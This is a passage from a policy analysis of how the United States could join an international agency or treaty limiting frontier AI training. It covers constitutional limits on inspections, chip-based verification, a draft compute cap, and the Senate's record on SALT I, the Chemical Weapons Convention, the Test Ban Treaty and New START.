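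The president could try starting with reporting alone. The Biden administration used an executive order to require reports from developers of very large models, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A statute would give the agency a more reliable supply of information.

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, would limit what inspectors could do, since a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The warrant can rest on a neutral inspection plan, so inspectors do not need evidence that the business has broken a rule. The Court exempts a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, but in 2015 it refused to add hotels, so Congress could not safely assume that AI companies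 would qualify.

The 2006 law on IAEA inspections in the United States could serve as a template for inspecting data centres. American officials first ask the owner for consent, and can seek an administrative warrant if the owner refuses. Wilfully obstructing an authorised visit is unlawful. Delay would do more harm at a data centre than at a reactor, because an operator can stop a training run or delete files in minutes, while moving a reactor's fuel is slow and leaves traces.

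Inspectors could also leak a developer's trade secrets. The most valuable include its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. The IAEA Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, but it also gives them the legal immunities they need for their work, so an American company might struggle to sue an inspector who leaked. The company might have a claim against its own government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality.

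The easiest solution would be to keep international inspectors away from model weights. They could count chips and examine power and usage records under managed access, while American officials with security clearances tested the models. Scholefield and colleagues report a similar idea, in which national institutes test models developed in their own countries and accept one another's results. This arrangement would be easier to defend in the Senate, but the United States and China would each have to trust the other country's institute to report on that country's models.

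Congress would also decide every year whether to pay the US contribution. The IAEA Participation Act of 1957 authorises "such sums as may be necessary", but it doesn't require Congress to appropriate them. Under the IAEA Statute, a member normally loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions. If an AI agency had the same rule, a Congress that disliked the agency could weaken the American position there by withholding funds, without passing a withdrawal law.

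### Are chips enough like uranium?

Nuclear inspectors track a scarce physical material. A country that wants a bomb must obtain uranium or plutonium and process it in specialised plants. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon. Inspectors can therefore compare the amount a country declared with the amount they measure.

Model weights are computer files that anyone with access can copy at almost no cost. Once a developer publishes them, no agency can count or recall the copies. China encourages such publication through its policy of promoting open-source models.

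Supporters of an AI agency reply that it should track chips instead. Training the most powerful models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and sit in large data centres. Scholefield and colleagues describe how authorities could follow chip sales through customs and financial records, find data centres from satellite images and electricity use, and require cloud companies to report large customers. Inspectors could then visit the sites. Chips could eventually carry identifiers that reveal their location, although this needs more research and might mean replacing or refitting existing hardware.

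Oversight based on computing power works well for the training of very large new models. It is much less effective for existing models, because they need far less computing power to run than to train. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold gradually covers fewer of the dangerous models. Researchers disagree on where regulation should start, and the thresholds in the review range from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a 10,000-fold difference.

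Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible form of verification, followed by remote sensing, inspections and monitoring built into chips. The United States can do much of the first two forms with its own agencies, without Senate approval. An international agency would add most through on-site inspections, which are harder to arrange and raise all the legal questions above.

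Even a perfect count of chips would not show whether a model was dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in how testers phrase their questions can greatly change the results. When the IAEA's board considers a breach, it can at least ask whether nuclear material is missing. An AI agency's board would often have to vote on disputed test results, and the developer's government would have an obvious reason to contest them.

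## A treaty limiting frontier AI, and how the Senate has voted on arms control

An agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, would go further than creating an inspection agency, because the U.S. government would have to stop American companies from training some models. The closest precedents are arms control agreements, and the Senate's record on them is mixed.

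### What the drafts would require

The most detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, because it thinks nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Their main limits concern the number of calculations used in training:

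| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 calculations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 calculations | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 calculations | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 calculations | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only at declared sites open to inspection |

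Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 calculations and about two years to reach 10^24. The limit on clusters is therefore meant to make large secret training runs too slow to be practical.

The ceiling is low compared with existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale without a special exemption.

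Governments would have 120 days to move every large cluster to a declared site. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing. A country could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, with access within 24 hours. But the council that approves these inspections would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would have to rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, whom the draft protects.

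The draft also restricts research on better training methods. The researchers cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling in five years could match one that takes about 240 times as much computing power today. A U.S. ban on publishing such research would face a First Amendment challenge.

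Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a similar cap on training should end. Finke compared earlier weapons and environmental agreements and found that none defined a measure of success that would end the restrictions. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

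The two texts also differ on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest-built frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Under their terms, a president who withdrew without asking Congress, as presidents now do, would oblige the United States to dismantle much of its AI industry.

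Senators would probably object most to two other parts of the longer draft. If the United States and China agreed on an amendment, it would take effect without approval from national legislatures. The Senate rejected this kind of arrangement in 1957, when it made US membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency conditional on the Senate voting on any amendments. The draft also lets countries use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against a project that breaks the rules, and asks other members not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation. By joining, the United States would accept in advance that such an attack on an American data centre could be legitimate.

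Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. One early step is a hotline between Washington and Beijing, which the incident channel announced in September partly provides.

### Which legal form it could take

A 1961 law limits the president's options. Under its current text, at 22 U.S.C. 2573, no action under any statute may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or a further act of Congress. Before 1994, the law covered any such limit, whether or not it was militarily significant.

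The section does not mention AI, so the question is whether a powerful model counts as an armament. The same chapter defines arms control to cover "armaments of all kinds", which strengthens the case for including models that the armed forces use to choose targets or attack computer networks. But another section deals separately with "technology with potential military application", which suggests that Congress did not regard every technology with military uses as an armament.

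The law would probably apply to a cap that stopped the Pentagon and its contractors from training better models. It probably would not apply to one that exempted defence, but that exemption would leave the most worrying projects unrestricted. A president might also argue that the law restricts only actions taken under statutes, not agreements made on the president's own constitutional authority.

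The 1961 law changes little for a full treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, since the United States would need new legislation anyway to punish companies that broke the rules. The law matters more if a president tries to accept limits without Congress, though even then it would not prevent a non-binding promise.

Richard Nixon used both routes that the law allows. In 1972 he and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. Nixon submitted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate, which approved it by 88 votes to 2. The other was a five-year Interim Agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers. Nixon asked both houses to approve it by joint resolution, a form of ordinary law. They did so by large majorities, after adding Senator Henry Jackson's request that a future treaty not leave the United States with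 smaller intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

This is a promising model for Finke's five-year cap. A temporary agreement could win approval as an ordinary law while negotiators worked on a permanent one. But the Senate tried to close this route in 2010, when it approved the New START nuclear treaty and declared that further agreements imposing militarily significant arms limits should be made only as treaties. That declaration expresses the Senate's position but does not repeal the 1961 law.

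Barack Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took a third route, in which the administration treated the deal as a set of political commitments that needed no vote. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Before the deal was finished, Congress responded by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Foreign Relations Committee had approved unanimously. The law let Congress vote to disapprove the deal and stopped Obama from lifting congressional sanctions during a review period.

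The review law gave Congress time and information, but the deal's opponents had to find the votes to block it. They needed 60 senators to end debate on a resolution of disapproval and got 58. If the resolution had passed, they would have needed two thirds of both houses to override Obama's veto. So 34 senators could have saved the deal, whereas a treaty would have needed 67 votes.

That made the deal easier to adopt but gave it little protection. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it. Trump did so in May 2018, without a vote in Congress. The SALT I Interim Agreement, by contrast, ran for its full five years, and both governments then said they would continue to observe it for a time. China would have good reason to ask whether an American promise on AI would last, as SALT I did, or be revoked by a later president,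 as the Iran deal was.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the most useful comparison for AI among the arms control treaties the Senate has approved, because it opened private companies to international inspectors. It bans chemical weapons, requires chemical plants to report certain activities, and lets any member request a challenge inspection.

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 13 votes to 5 in April 1996. Senate leaders cancelled the floor vote after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, raised objections. The convention went back to the committee, whose chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed it. In April 1997 party leaders agreed to remove it from the committee.

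Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention argued that inspectors could not reliably find small, hidden stocks of poison gas, and intelligence officials conceded that they could not be highly confident of detecting every violation. Supporters replied that inspections would still make cheating harder, and that the United States had less to lose from imperfect verification because it was already required by law to destroy most of its own chemical weapons. Supporters of a cap on AI cannot make that last argument, because American companies are still building the technology the cap would restrict.

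On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, with all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans in favour. Helms and Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, had negotiated 28 conditions. One required search warrants when an owner refused entry, and another barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The Senate removed five more conditions, including one that would have delayed ratification until the president could certify a high level of confidence in verification.

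Dole had endorsed the convention the day before the vote. Clinton won over the majority leader, Trent Lott, partly by promising to withdraw if other countries used the convention's provisions on trade and technology to spread chemical weapons. Clinton had also agreed to reorganise the government's foreign affairs agencies, as Helms wanted. The main chemical industry association supported the convention, since American companies would have faced trade restrictions if the United States stayed out.

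Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for restricting private industry in order to keep an international promise. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, much as the American protocol with the IAEA does.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999

Two years later, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a ban on nuclear test explosions. Clinton had submitted it in September 1997, but Helms held it in committee while demanding that the administration first send the Senate other agreements. Democrats pressed for action. At the end of September 1999, Lott unexpectedly offered a vote within about two weeks, and the Democrats accepted before they had the votes to win.

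The Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on 7 October, the day before the floor debate opened, and did not report the treaty. Senators had little time to negotiate conditions like those of 1997. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused.

The treaty's global network of sensors could detect ordinary nuclear explosions, but opponents argued that it might miss very small ones. Members could also request an inspection, which needed 30 votes on the treaty's 51-country executive council. Senators also disagreed about whether computer simulations and laboratory experiments could keep old American warheads reliable without nuclear tests, and the directors of the weapons laboratories could not promise that they would.

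The vote on 13 October was 48 in favour and 51 against, with one senator voting present. Only four Republicans supported the treaty. Richard Lugar, one of the Senate's leading supporters of arms control, voted against it. The rushed schedule made defeat more likely, but Lugar's vote suggests that the treaty's substance was also a problem. The treaty formally returned to the committee, where a later Senate could still take it up.

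### New START, 2010

New START, which Obama submitted to the Senate in May 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. This time the Foreign Relations Committee did much more of the work. Its Democratic chairman, John Kerry, and Lugar, now its senior Republican, held a long series of hearings and wrote a resolution that addressed Republican concerns. The committee approved it 14 to 4 in September, with three Republicans in favour. Risch, who later became chairman, voted against it.

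New START allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year and regular exchanges of data. Critics said that this was less than the original START treaty of 1991 had allowed and that Russia could exploit the gaps. But American inspections in Russia had stopped when the 1991 treaty expired in December 2009, so supporters could say that rejecting New START would leave the United States with no inspectors there. An AI treaty would have the same advantage, since American inspectors have no access to Chinese data centres now.

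Senators on both sides used a test associated with Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Ronald Reagan. Under that test, verification is adequate if it can reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. An AI agreement might pass the test for large new data centres, which take months to build and use a lot of electricity. It would be less likely to pass for secret research or for a breach at an existing site, where a developer could start a prohibited training run within a day.

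The Senate consented to New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans joining all 58 members of the Democratic caucus. Military leaders had supported the treaty, and Obama had assured senators that it would not limit American missile defences. Some Republicans voted for it after securing his promise of about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons.

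The treaty ran for its full ten years and a five-year extension, though Finke notes that Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired. No successor treaty is in force.

Verification was contested in all three debates, and none of the treaties could be verified perfectly. In 1997 and 2010, supporters had time to negotiate and the backing of the people the treaty would affect most, who were chemical companies in 1997 and military commanders in 2010. AI companies' support for a cap is uncertain. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In saying so, neither endorsed a cap as low as 10^24 calculations.

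### The Senate that takes office in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They took nine Senate seats from Republicans and won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). The Associated Press counts 56 Democratic seats in the new Senate, including those of two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026).

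If every senator voted and the whole Democratic caucus was in favor, a treaty would need 11 Republican votes. An agreement approved as an ordinary law, as SALT I was, would need only four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, plus a majority in the House, which Democrats could supply alone. Needing seven fewer Republican votes in the Senate is the main political reason to prefer the SALT I route.

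Eleven Republican votes are possible, since 13 Republicans voted for New START, although only two of them, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, were still in the Senate at the start of 2026. A Republican president would also find it easier than Obama did to persuade Republican senators, just as Nixon could win support for arms control from conservatives who would have distrusted a Democrat.

The Arms Control Association reports that Chris Coons of Delaware is set to replace Risch as chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in January, because Jeanne Shaheen is leaving the Senate. Shaheen was one of the chief advocates of New START. Coons could hold hearings on an AI agreement, but he could not make Trump negotiate one or submit it to the Senate. Unlike Helms, he would have little reason to delay an agreement that his party supported.

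Some senators have already asked for an agreement. On 23 September 2026, as Xi's state visit began, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump. They wanted him to discuss standards for developing and testing AI, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification" of whatever the two leaders agreed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The announcement calls for a "formal agreement", but the passages it quotes do not propose a cap on training or cover whether the Senate should vote.

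The signatories would supply about a quarter of the votes for a treaty, and wanting talks is a much smaller commitment than accepting Chinese inspectors. Senators have also struggled to agree on domestic rules. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on an AI safety bill between Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by late September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election. If senators cannot agree on safety rules for American companies, they are unlikely to agree on penalties to enforce an international cap.

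Trump's position moved a little in November, but not far enough to support a treaty capping AI training, which would be among the most robust forms of AI regulation. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

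The new majority cannot get around the president because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Win Control of Congress* (2026), Democrats do not have enough votes to override vetoes. They could still use hearings and spending bills to prepare for verification, for instance by funding research on chips that reveal their location. Without that preparation, a later president would have to invent the inspection system while negotiating the treaty.

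### Does the two-thirds rule block agreements or make them last?

Critics of the two-thirds rule say that it lets a minority defeat useful agreements. The 17 least populous states elect enough senators to block a treaty, but have less than a tenth of the country's people. The rule also discourages presidents from submitting treaties. This could be a serious problem for AI, because a treaty that waited in committee for several years might set limits for technology that had since been replaced.

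Defenders answer that a treaty with 67 votes has support in both parties, so the next president is less likely to abandon it and other governments have more reason to trust it. There is some evidence for this. In a 2019 study of thousands of American agreements, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that treaties tended to outlast congressional-executive agreements. This may be partly because presidents choose the treaty form for promises they already expect to keep.

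Recent withdrawals weaken the defenders' case. Trump's first administration withdrew from at least 12 major international agreements, five of them treaties that the Senate had approved, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023). Those five treaties had broad Senate support when they were ratified.

Congress has tried to stop presidents from withdrawing from one treaty on their own. A December 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It appears to be the first statute to bar a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*, and no court has directly settled whether Congress can do so. Congress could protect an AI agreement in the same way, including one it had approved as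 an ordinary law. If courts upheld that protection, an agreement passed with the support of 60 senators could be harder to leave than most treaties are today.
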